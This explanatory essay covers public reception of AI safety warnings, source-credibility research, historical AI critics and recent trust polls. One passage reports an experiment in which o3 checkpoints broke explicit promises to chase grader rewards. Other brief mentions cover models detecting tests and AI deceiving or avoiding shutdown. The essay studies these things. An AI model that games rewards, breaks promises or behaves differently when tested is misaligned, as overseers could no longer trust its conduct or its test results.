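# How the public receives AI safety proposals, and how a speaker's life story affects belief

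## What a non-specialist judges when someone warns about AI

An AI safety proposal combines a claim that artificial intelligence could cause serious harm with a measure meant to prevent it, such as testing, regulation or a pause in development. Researchers, company leaders, campaigners and former employees present these proposals to voters, journalists and legislators, most of whom lack the training to follow the technical argument fully. Many of them therefore also consider the speaker's degrees and prizes, financial interests and way of life, and whether the speaker has given up a job or had a death in the family.

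The speaker effect is the difference in belief or support when different people deliver the same message. Psychologists have measured it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly on subjects other than AI. Their results are some evidence that the effect also occurs with AI, but weaker evidence than direct tests would provide.

### One argument, and where the checking stops

Many warnings rest on an argument about training. Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing it out line by line. An automated grader scores the system's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, the system can learn behaviour that scores well during training but departs from their intention elsewhere.

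Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe two older cases. One program, rewarded for collecting a coin in a game, learned to run to the right. Another, built to detect pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. A non-specialist can follow these cases and compare them to a school that raises its exam results without teaching its pupils more.

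An outsider will find it harder to settle whether the same thing happens in powerful systems. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies further on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that the original training run had made the model's conduct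 depend more on what the grader rewards, but a voter cannot rerun the experiment and would struggle to spot a flaw in it.

A non-specialist has to take the later steps of the argument even more on trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to trust that testing would catch the problem before release. The problem would not automatically lead to catastrophe either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a goal that leaves something out is dangerous only given certain tasks, surroundings and available actions. Specialists even disagree about the word "goal". Among the experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one attributed the harm to human values imprinted on the model and denied that AI has goals of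 its own, while another was willing to call a subtask on a system's own checklist a goal.

A listener who accepts the danger still has to decide whether a proposed rule would reduce it, but even policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and how well the safeguards work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Non-specialists who hear a warning about AI look for something they can assess, such as a real case of harm or the speaker. In a consultancy's focus groups, described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants found catastrophic risk plausible only once the script included a real case of harm. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) describes laypeople as replacing the question of what is true with the question of whom to believe. How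 sensible this is depends on how reliably the things they notice about a speaker indicate whether the speaker's claims are true.

### Four outcomes

A warning about AI may succeed by convincing people that the risk is real, winning their support for a particular measure, leading them to rank the issue above others, or getting them to act, for instance by writing to a representative or changing their vote. It can easily achieve one of these without the others. For example, someone can believe that AI might escape human control and still oppose a pause because they think other countries would carry on.

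Some surveys measure belief in the risk separately from support for acting on it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses one seven-point scale for whether respondents see AI as an opportunity or a risk to society, and another for whether they think it requires regulation. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked about probability and priority. At the event, held at Harvard, Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke on the danger of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Kestin then raised objections in a conversation with him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, although the group's average estimate of the risk was 50.5%. Afterwards, agreement was 96% and the average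 estimate was 56.9%.

Agreement of that kind is also a weak measure of importance, because a respondent can call any number of issues a priority, while ranking forces a choice. Ratings and rankings can also give different results. In an experiment on anti-vaping messages, Lim and Schmälzle (2024), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, gave 142 young adults 30 messages, half of them written by an AI model, and told only some readers which were which. The labels changed how readers rated the messages but did not significantly change how they ranked them.

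The widest gap is probably between judging a warning and acting on it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that readers thought texts about artificial sweeteners were more credible after the texts had passed through a chain of AI systems, but there was no matching change in what readers intended to do. Even people who report an intention in a survey may not act on it. On AI risk, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation.

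### Source credibility

Source credibility is how far listeners think a speaker knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). Psychologists at Yale introduced this division in the 1950s. Credibility is the listener's impression, so people can believe a fraud or doubt an honest expert.

The classic experiment is reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). Yale history students read booklets of four short articles on current questions: whether antihistamines should stay on sale without prescription, whether an atomic submarine was feasible, whether the steel industry was to blame for a shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either could carry the name of a trusted or a distrusted source. For example, the same text on submarines appeared under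 the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then again straight after reading and four weeks later.

The main analysis used the 61 students present on all three occasions. The share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article, minus the share in which it moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. On submarines, the figures were 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. Trusted sources did not do better on every topic. On the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist had slightly more influence than *Fortune* magazine.

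Students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, scoring 3.36 and 3.26 out of 4 on a quiz, so the source affected what they accepted but not how much they learned. Four weeks later, trusted sources had lost their advantage in changing opinions, with a net change of about 12% compared with 14% for distrusted sources. This was apparently because readers no longer connected the content with its author. Hovland and Weiss expected no such fading when people closely associate a communicator with a position, which may well be true of the best-known people who warn about AI. The study had no neutral source, so we cannot tell whether Oppenheimer's name made the content more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so.

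Later researchers divided trustworthiness further. Hendriks and colleagues developed the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, in which people rate an expert on a seven-point scale between each of 14 pairs of opposite adjectives. Six pairs, such as competent and incompetent, measure expertise. Four measure integrity, meaning honesty and adherence to scientific standards, and four measure benevolence, meaning concern for other people and society.

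To see whether readers use the three scales differently, Hendriks and colleagues showed 137 people, mostly young and well educated, a blog post on neurology and six possible authors. A medical student in his third semester scored 3.80 for expertise and 4.62 for integrity. Readers thought he knew little but did not consider him less honest for it. A university neurologist whose colleagues had reported him for withholding inconvenient findings scored 2.40 for integrity and 4.75 for expertise. Another university neurologist, who had pledged to publish all his data, scored 5.93 and 5.90. Readers rated his expertise more than a point higher than the first neurologist's, although nothing in the descriptions suggested he knew more about neurology.

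If this carries over to AI, which the experiment did not test, accusing a speaker of bad faith would also make them seem somewhat less competent. Integrity and benevolence are hard to separate in practice. Ratings of the two correlated at 0.71 in one of the Muenster samples, and a later experiment, *No harm in being self-corrective*, merged them into a single scale.

### Arguments and cues

People rely on the speaker to varying degrees. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that persuasion takes one of two routes. On the central route, a person weighs the arguments. On the peripheral route, a person relies on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or likability, and thinks little about the issue itself. The route depends on whether the person has the motivation and ability to work through the arguments.

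Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the part about motivation. They played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. Half the students heard that the university might introduce the exam the following year, when they might have to take it; the other half heard that it would come in ten years. Half heard strong arguments, such as data on exam results at other universities, and half heard weak ones, such as a story about a friend of the author. The experimenters attributed the arguments either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

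The table gives each group's average attitude as a standardised score, where a higher score means a more favourable view of the exam. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Arguments | Next year, expert source | Next year, inexpert source | In ten years, expert source | In ten years, inexpert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

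Strong arguments beat weak ones by about a full point when the students might have to sit the exam themselves, and the source made no significant difference. When the exam was ten years off, the source mattered and the quality of the arguments had no significant effect. Weak arguments from the professor's commission then scored above strong ones from the high-school class, although with about 18 students to a group that gap could be chance. The only two groups significantly more favourable than students who had heard nothing were those given strong arguments about an exam they might have to sit. Some of the expert's apparent influence in the ten-year condition may therefore come from students reacting against the schoolchildren.

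Chaiken (1980) had found much the same a year earlier. Uninvolved listeners responded to a likable speaker, while involved listeners responded more to six arguments than to two. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself serve as a cue, because a listener can count them without considering any, so they varied quality and kept the number fixed. However, a later dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, describes the results of studies on this kind of involvement as "somewhat unstable".

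A warning that AI could cause extinction at an unknown date probably resembles the exam in ten years, and a warning about job losses next year probably resembles the exam next spring, so the speaker should count for more when the warning is about extinction. But the Missouri students could all judge an argument about exams once they had a reason to try. A parent who is badly frightened by AI has a strong reason to assess the claim about graders and hidden goals but may still be unable to, and would then have to rely on the speaker however much they cared.

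### Isolating the speaker, and the steps in between

Researchers measure a speaker effect with a survey experiment. They randomly assign respondents to different speakers, give everyone the same message and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior opinion, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the speaker.

The design needs both random assignment and the same text for every group. The Harvard talk had one speaker and no comparison group, so the rise in estimated risk could reflect Soares, his arguments, or the pressure on an audience to agree with the person it has just heard. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts received randomly assigned texts, including a passage by the textbook author Stuart Russell and another by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Each author came with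 his own text, so any difference between the groups could have come from the name or the writing.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested the effects of the message and the messenger separately. They assigned 2,142 Americans to read a favourable or an unfavourable text about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to a scientist or to a news outlet, or to read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised belief that AI would help the environment by 20.4 points when attributed to the scientist and 20.7 when attributed to the news outlet. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. Of the many outcomes they measured, the messenger made a significant difference to only one, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and a single such result can easily arise by chance. The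 two messengers differed only mildly, since the news version reported scientists' findings, and the texts were about energy use rather than safety.

In the same experiment, the size of the effect depended on which outcome was measured. Across both messengers, the unfavourable text changed belief by 29 points, support for regulating AI companies by 5 and intended use of AI by 9. The favourable text changed belief by 21 points but hardly changed intended use.

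Researchers usually also want to know how an effect comes about, so they look for a mediator, the step through which a cause works. If a speaker's resignation makes listeners think she is more honest, and this makes them more inclined to believe her, perceived honesty is the mediator. In the simplest calculation, the researcher estimates how much the resignation raises perceived honesty and how much belief rises with each point of perceived honesty, then multiplies the two to get the indirect effect. Suppose the resignation raises perceived honesty by half a point, and each point goes with four more points of belief. The indirect effect is then two points. If the resignation raised belief by three points in total, the remaining point came about in some other way.

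Zhang (2026) lists an analysis of this type on AI in the data for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. In that experiment, 635 Chinese adults read a mock social-media post about an AI risk from one of six kinds of source, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI.

Such calculations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researcher randomises the speaker but only observes the mediator. People may rate a speaker as honest because they already accept the message. Something similar happened in Missouri, where students rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after hearing strong arguments and 4.9 after hearing weak ones. That gap was larger than the one between ratings of the professor's commission and the high-school class. A firmer test varies the suspected step directly, for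 example by telling only some hearers that the speaker once hid results. Even then, one fact can change several impressions at once, as when the neurologist who withheld his findings scored poorly on benevolence as well as integrity.

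## Early warnings about AI and how their authors' lives were read, 1947 to 2022

The evidence of how people received the first scientists' warnings about thinking machines consists mostly of book reviews, letters between colleagues and press coverage. Polls about these speakers are scarce, and no one at the time ran an experiment that randomly varied the speaker. These sources show how critics and editors used a speaker's life, but they provide very little evidence of whether that life changed anyone's mind. Most of the reviewers were also scientists who could judge the technical argument for themselves, so ordinary readers may have weighed the same biographical facts differently.

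### Norbert Wiener

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had done military research during the Second World War. After the war, an engineer at Boeing, which was developing guided missiles, asked him for one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), a letter printed in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent, and that guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He said he would publish nothing more that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere, so his refusal was only a protest.

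The letter is about missiles and does not mention thinking machines, but it began the public career in which Wiener later warned about them. The magazine's editor introduced him as one of many scientists who had "served their country faithfully during the war", and called his ideas essential to winning it. Readers therefore learned of his wartime service before they read that he had refused the military, which might have led some to suspect him of disloyalty.

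In *Pure Science*, a two-part column in the American socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's letter the credo of "an honest and courageous man", but criticised its reasoning in the second part, a week later. Fenwick argued that nobody can tell in advance which findings will have military uses, so Wiener's rule seemed to require scientists to suppress all of them. Fenwick also objected that Wiener had not explained why killing civilians with missiles was worse than killing them by area bombing. Fenwick thought that some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards than he did but were more logically consistent.

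Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, distinguishes two kinds of authority in Wiener's politics: Wiener spoke about the arms race as a well-known scientist with no expertise in it, and about automation as an expert and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His 1948 book on cybernetics sold unexpectedly well. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that within three years he had gone from being a "longhair" to a prophet with an audience of "hardheaded businessmen". According to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, the *New York Times* invited an article from him in 1949 and asked him to rewrite it, but never published it.

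*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, makes an argument that people who warn about AI still use. A checkers program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice, so its maker no longer had full control of it. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so even someone with an off switch may understand a mistake too late to prevent it. The machine pursues the purpose its makers gave it, which may differ from the one they intended.

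Wiener imagined a machine that learned from war games how to fight a nuclear war. If the game's rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people had better be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired. He wrote that understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance, but he proposed few concrete measures and did not say who should make sure it did.

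From his own life, he emphasized his record as a forecaster. He opened by recalling the predictions in his earlier book and proposed to take stock of them. He was also open about what he did not know. He reported that some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but declined to make a forecast himself because he was no chess expert.

The press coverage was cruder than Wiener's argument, which was about badly chosen purposes. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper story headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes coverage that cast him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines would rule people. An interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* treated him as one of the world's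 foremost computer experts. Wiener told the interviewer that the danger was real and came essentially from intellectual laziness.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* four months after the article. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This only partly answers Wiener, whose argument did not require the machine to have a will. His war machine does what its scoring rules reward, and the harm comes from those rules.

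Two decades later, in draft comments for the editor of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier, calmer paper but wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He also argued that computers had contributed a great deal to human progress and that the fears had proved largely unjustified. But the phrase encourages readers to treat Wiener's 1960 argument as a symptom of his state of mind.

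### Joseph Weizenbaum and his reviewers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had left Nazi Germany as a boy with his Jewish family. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. People responded to it as if it understood them, and some psychiatrists considered using such programs with patients. This disturbed Weizenbaum so much that he wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In it, he distinguishes deciding, which a program can do, from choosing, which requires judgement. The Social Science Research Council summarises his position as being that AI may be possible, but computers should never make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

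In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at Stanford, reduced the book to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that we should not cause anyone to treat people as less than "whole persons". The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe some human experience. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them. Buchanan found the first premise hard to apply, since we sometimes want officials to treat us as anonymous units, as when we vote.

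Buchanan also questioned whether other people can rely on a scientist's conscience. Weizenbaum had urged his colleagues to refuse work that their "inner voice" told them was wrong. Buchanan answered that we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it does not necessarily make us safer. The same objection applies to anyone who offers their own moral seriousness as a reason to believe them. Buchanan thought Wiener had raised the same concerns as Weizenbaum in a less inflammatory and more constructive way.

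In a review written for the *New York Times*, the geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg (1976) brought up both Weizenbaum's career and the Nazi past. He predicted that some readers would be drawn to the book's anti-technology slogans, "which the author's technical reputation will make the more persuasive". He added that non-specialists would have to look closely to tell Weizenbaum's beliefs from the scientific consensus. Nobody tested this prediction of a speaker effect.

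Weizenbaum feared that intelligent machines would seem to justify treating people as mere machines. Lederberg wrote that Weizenbaum's position was "colored by the experience of Nazi Germany", but he also gave a counterargument that did not depend on Weizenbaum's background. He pointed out that the Nazis had not thought of human beings as mechanisms, but believed in a special life force and thought that their own people had more than an equal share of it.

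John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote the most hostile review. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) presented the book as an illustration of the views of Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, three critics of technology. A later draft traced the book's rhetoric and political assumptions to the "new left" and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, likened the first charge to calling someone a "commie" and described the second as "simply indecent". He did not bring up his own history, and he mentioned Hitler and Himmler only as examples of the very few people he would call bad.

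Much of the review was nevertheless about the book's claims. McCarthy listed what he took to be its five main points, and Weizenbaum replied that McCarthy had misread several. According to McCarthy, Weizenbaum claimed in the book that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum had in fact written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He claimed that this intelligence would always be alien in some human matters, because computers do not learn about the world as humans do.

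McCarthy answered two days later with the example of people who can neither see nor hear but still develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. The argument has merit but is not decisive, because a deaf and blind child still has a human body and grows up among people who care for it, and a machine would lack that upbringing.

They made less progress on therapy. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects, and he did not think such a treatment could count as a cure. McCarthy then dropped the point because no existing program was good enough to defend. His main concern about the broader moral argument was who would enforce it. He thought that if people came to regard some research as "obscene", others would soon propose ways to prevent it.

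McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, conceded that his sentence about the new left was "not central" and would have to go unless he could make it clearer. He also proposed a debate that would leave out academic politics and the intellectual sources of both men's views, which implies he thought his case could stand without the personal material. Weizenbaum did correspond with Mumford, though tracing his ideas to Mumford would not show that they are false. Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, draws on their letters to argue that people have wrongly treated Weizenbaum as a lone prophet.

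Weizenbaum's manner also drew attention away from his argument. Ben Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, written at MIT, found important concerns in the book but thought that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers obscured them. His reputation for harshness lasted into the 1980s. When Weizenbaum criticised a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck in 1983, they replied in The New York Review of Books and called him "the Torquemada of computing", after the head of the Spanish Inquisition.

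### Bill Joy

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might build them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them.

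Much of the essay is autobiography. Joy described his childhood reading, his years writing software and a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which persuaded him that intelligent robots might arrive within decades. He wrote that his own work might help build the technology that replaced humanity, and that this made him very uncomfortable.

Joy also described reading a passage in a book by Kurzweil about how people might drift into dependence on machines. He learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy condemned Kaczynski but still thought the reasoning in the passage had some merit and needed an answer. Most readers see Kaczynski's name before they read the argument, and may never give it the same consideration.

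John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had projected the technologies forward while leaving society out. They pointed out that public opposition to genetically modified food had already slowed one of his three technologies, and argued that institutions would shape the others too. Their title grouped him with the "doom-and-gloom technofuturists", but their argument did not depend on who he was. It is strongest on genetic engineering, where they had an example, but that example is less reassuring about a technology that could do irreversible damage before the public had time to object.

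### Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk

Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, both famous for work in other fields, warned about AI in 2014. Hawking, a physicist, told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak, which used a basic form of AI, so his illness was part of the story from the start. Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at MIT in October that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and suggested regulatory oversight at the national or international level.

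Many AI researchers thought the two men's fame was giving the claim more weight than it deserved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, complained in 2017 that Hawking and others who called AI an existential threat did not work in AI themselves. He thought people in the field knew how hard it was to make anything work. He had also disputed the claim itself in 2014, arguing that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

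The complaint about expertise is a fair reason to give Hawking's word little weight on how fast AI would progress, but it does not refute the claim itself, which Hawking and Musk had not invented. Hawking had put his name to a newspaper article on the subject in May 2014 with Stuart Russell, the co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Musk was recommending a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Readers who discounted the two celebrities still had to consider Russell's view.

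### Makers, celebrities and what became of their warnings

Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy all came to fear something they had helped to create. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) said the founders of his field were in an uncomfortable moral position. A maker's experience can be evidence, but it often supports less than readers conclude from it. Weizenbaum had seen people confide in ELIZA, which gave him some evidence about how people treat machines that talk, but not about whether a computer would ever understand a person.

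Some critics attributed Wiener's and Weizenbaum's fears to temperament or personal history. That was harder to do with an outsider like Hawking, so critics objected to his lack of expertise instead. Fame probably won Hawking and Musk a hearing, since by 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the same danger for more than a decade with a far smaller audience. But AI had also improved quickly in the years just before 2014, and that alone would have made editors more interested.

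None of the three makers gave up a post in order to speak. Geoffrey Hinton later did so when he left Google, which Timnit Gebru had already left in a dispute over a critical paper. Wiener did, however, change his work. According to Triclot, he turned away from computing, where most of the money was military, to design artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people. He also came to think secrecy was useless because others would soon make the same discoveries, so he chose publicity. He and the car workers' leader Walter Reuther discussed creating a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists on automation, but it never came about.

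Weizenbaum's book did not stop research on AI, and he and McCarthy were still arguing ten years later, as in McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986). People kept reading the book, particularly in Germany, where the translation reached its fifteenth printing in 2020 (Sarasin, 2022). No government adopted Joy's proposal of relinquishment, and the United States increased its spending on nanotechnology in the years after his essay. Musk's warning led to money and organisations well before it led to regulation. He gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 and helped found OpenAI at the end of that year.

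The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes the war-game passage from Wiener's 1960 article for its strong overlap with current concerns about AI. Pessimists Archive instead treats Wiener's failed predictions as a reason to doubt people who warn about AI now. That argument is stronger against his forecasts of mass unemployment than against the 1960 article, which gave no date for machines escaping control.

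## Whom the public trusts on AI, and how trust differs between groups

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Several of those leaders are among the best-known people warning about AI, which means that many Americans distrust prominent speakers who share their concern.

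The percentages of respondents who were concerned and who were distrustful add up to 147%, so at least 47% were both. By the same calculation, at least 60% both distrusted the leaders and supported independent standards. Someone who thinks that AI is dangerous and that untrustworthy people are building it has two reasons to want outside standards.

Some of these respondents may have been thinking of a different danger than the one company leaders describe. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

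### Polls about AI and polls about speakers

Other polls from autumn 2026 found similar levels of worry, but they mostly asked about the technology. 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast in an AP-NORC poll, which Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covered on 8 October. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it.

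YouGov had already found in December 2025 that 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. The question's wording probably matters a great deal. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, cited in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race.

In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could. Only 26% thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The poll supports the conclusion that most people do not dismiss the warnings as advertising, which is weaker than Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying"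 what the leaders say. People who see a risk may have formed that view from something else, such as news of an accident or their own use of the products.

Polls that ask about speakers use "trust" to mean different things. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked people on 13 November to rate the leaders of major AI companies. A CNBC Generation Lab poll asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent AI leaders to act responsibly, and Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports majority distrust. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 whether they trusted AI developers to give safety enough priority, and 70% did not.

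None of these questions measures whether people believe company leaders' warnings about AI. People who don't trust a company to act responsibly might even find its chief executive's warning more believable, because they already expect the company to build something harmful.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and asked whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. Sixty-nine percent included AI researchers at universities or non-profits, or international bodies, among their choices. Far fewer chose companies and their leaders, and one in five trusted nobody.

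That last group, the people who trust nobody, matters most to anyone choosing a speaker for an AI safety proposal. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report of the survey, 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody. The figure was 35% among people who had never used AI, 31% among Republican women and 29% among both conservatives and rural residents. Many people worried about AI therefore reject every expert on the list rather than simply waiting for one to lead them.

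Bryson Gillette also sorted respondents by how many questions about current AI capabilities they answered correctly. The lowest-scoring 15% trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. High scorers were more worried about the risks and preferred university researchers, although 26% of them trusted nobody. The test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans or act to avoid being shut down. People who had heard and accepted warnings about AI would have scored better for that reason alone, so the results don't establish that knowledge makes people wary of companies.

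### AI scientists and other scientists

The public trusts university researchers, but Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that people show AI scientists less goodwill than scientists in general. They surveyed a national panel of American adults about climate science in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about AI science and science in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716).

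Respondents rated each field on 13 statements, from 1 to 5, which the researchers grouped into five factors:

- credibility, such as whether scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values
- prudence, such as whether their work has unintended consequences
- unbiasedness, or whether they can keep their own biases out of their work
- self-correction, or whether the field catches mistakes and prevents fraud
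- benefit, to the country and to the respondent

AI science scored significantly lower overall than both science in general and climate science. The table shows five of the statements. Higher scores are more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means people think the field causes them.

| Statement | AI science, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
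| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Shares my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefits me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues emphasise unintended consequences, on which AI received its lowest score in both years. But the gap between AI and science in general was slightly larger on trustworthiness, where AI scored 0.59 points lower, than on unintended consequences, where it scored 0.52 lower. On competence, the gap was only 0.26. People seem to accept that AI scientists are competent but to be less sure of their honesty and values.

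These ratings may underestimate how willing people are to believe a scientist who warns about AI, because the phrase "AI scientists" covers both the people building the technology and the people criticising it. A respondent convinced by a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton would have good reason to say that AI science causes unintended harm.

Liberals and conservatives differed less over AI scientists than over scientists in general. In 2025, liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. The gap was smaller for AI scientists mainly because liberals trusted them less than they trusted other scientists. For climate science, the gap was 1.32 points in 2023.

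Walter and colleagues conclude that AI had not yet become a partisan subject, and their figures on media use fit that conclusion. Ideology and the outlets people followed together accounted for 49% of the variation in views of climate science, 38% for science in general and 7% for AI. Fox News viewers had noticeably lower opinions of climate science and of science in general, but not of AI science in 2025. The study does not show whether coverage shaped these opinions or people chose outlets that already suited them.

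### Trust in other countries

Most of these polls are American. The largest international comparison concerns scientists of every kind. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, found fairly high trust, averaging 3.62 on a five-point scale. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* describes the data, which come from 71,922 people surveyed between November 2022 and August 2023. Here too, people were surer of scientists' ability than of their character, with 78% thinking them qualified and 57% thinking most of them honest. In most of the countries, being on the left or the right had no clear connection with trust in scientists, so the American pattern does not hold everywhere.

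That average may not hold for AI researchers, because the American results show that one field can score much lower. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises earlier research for assuming that people trust all scientific occupations equally.

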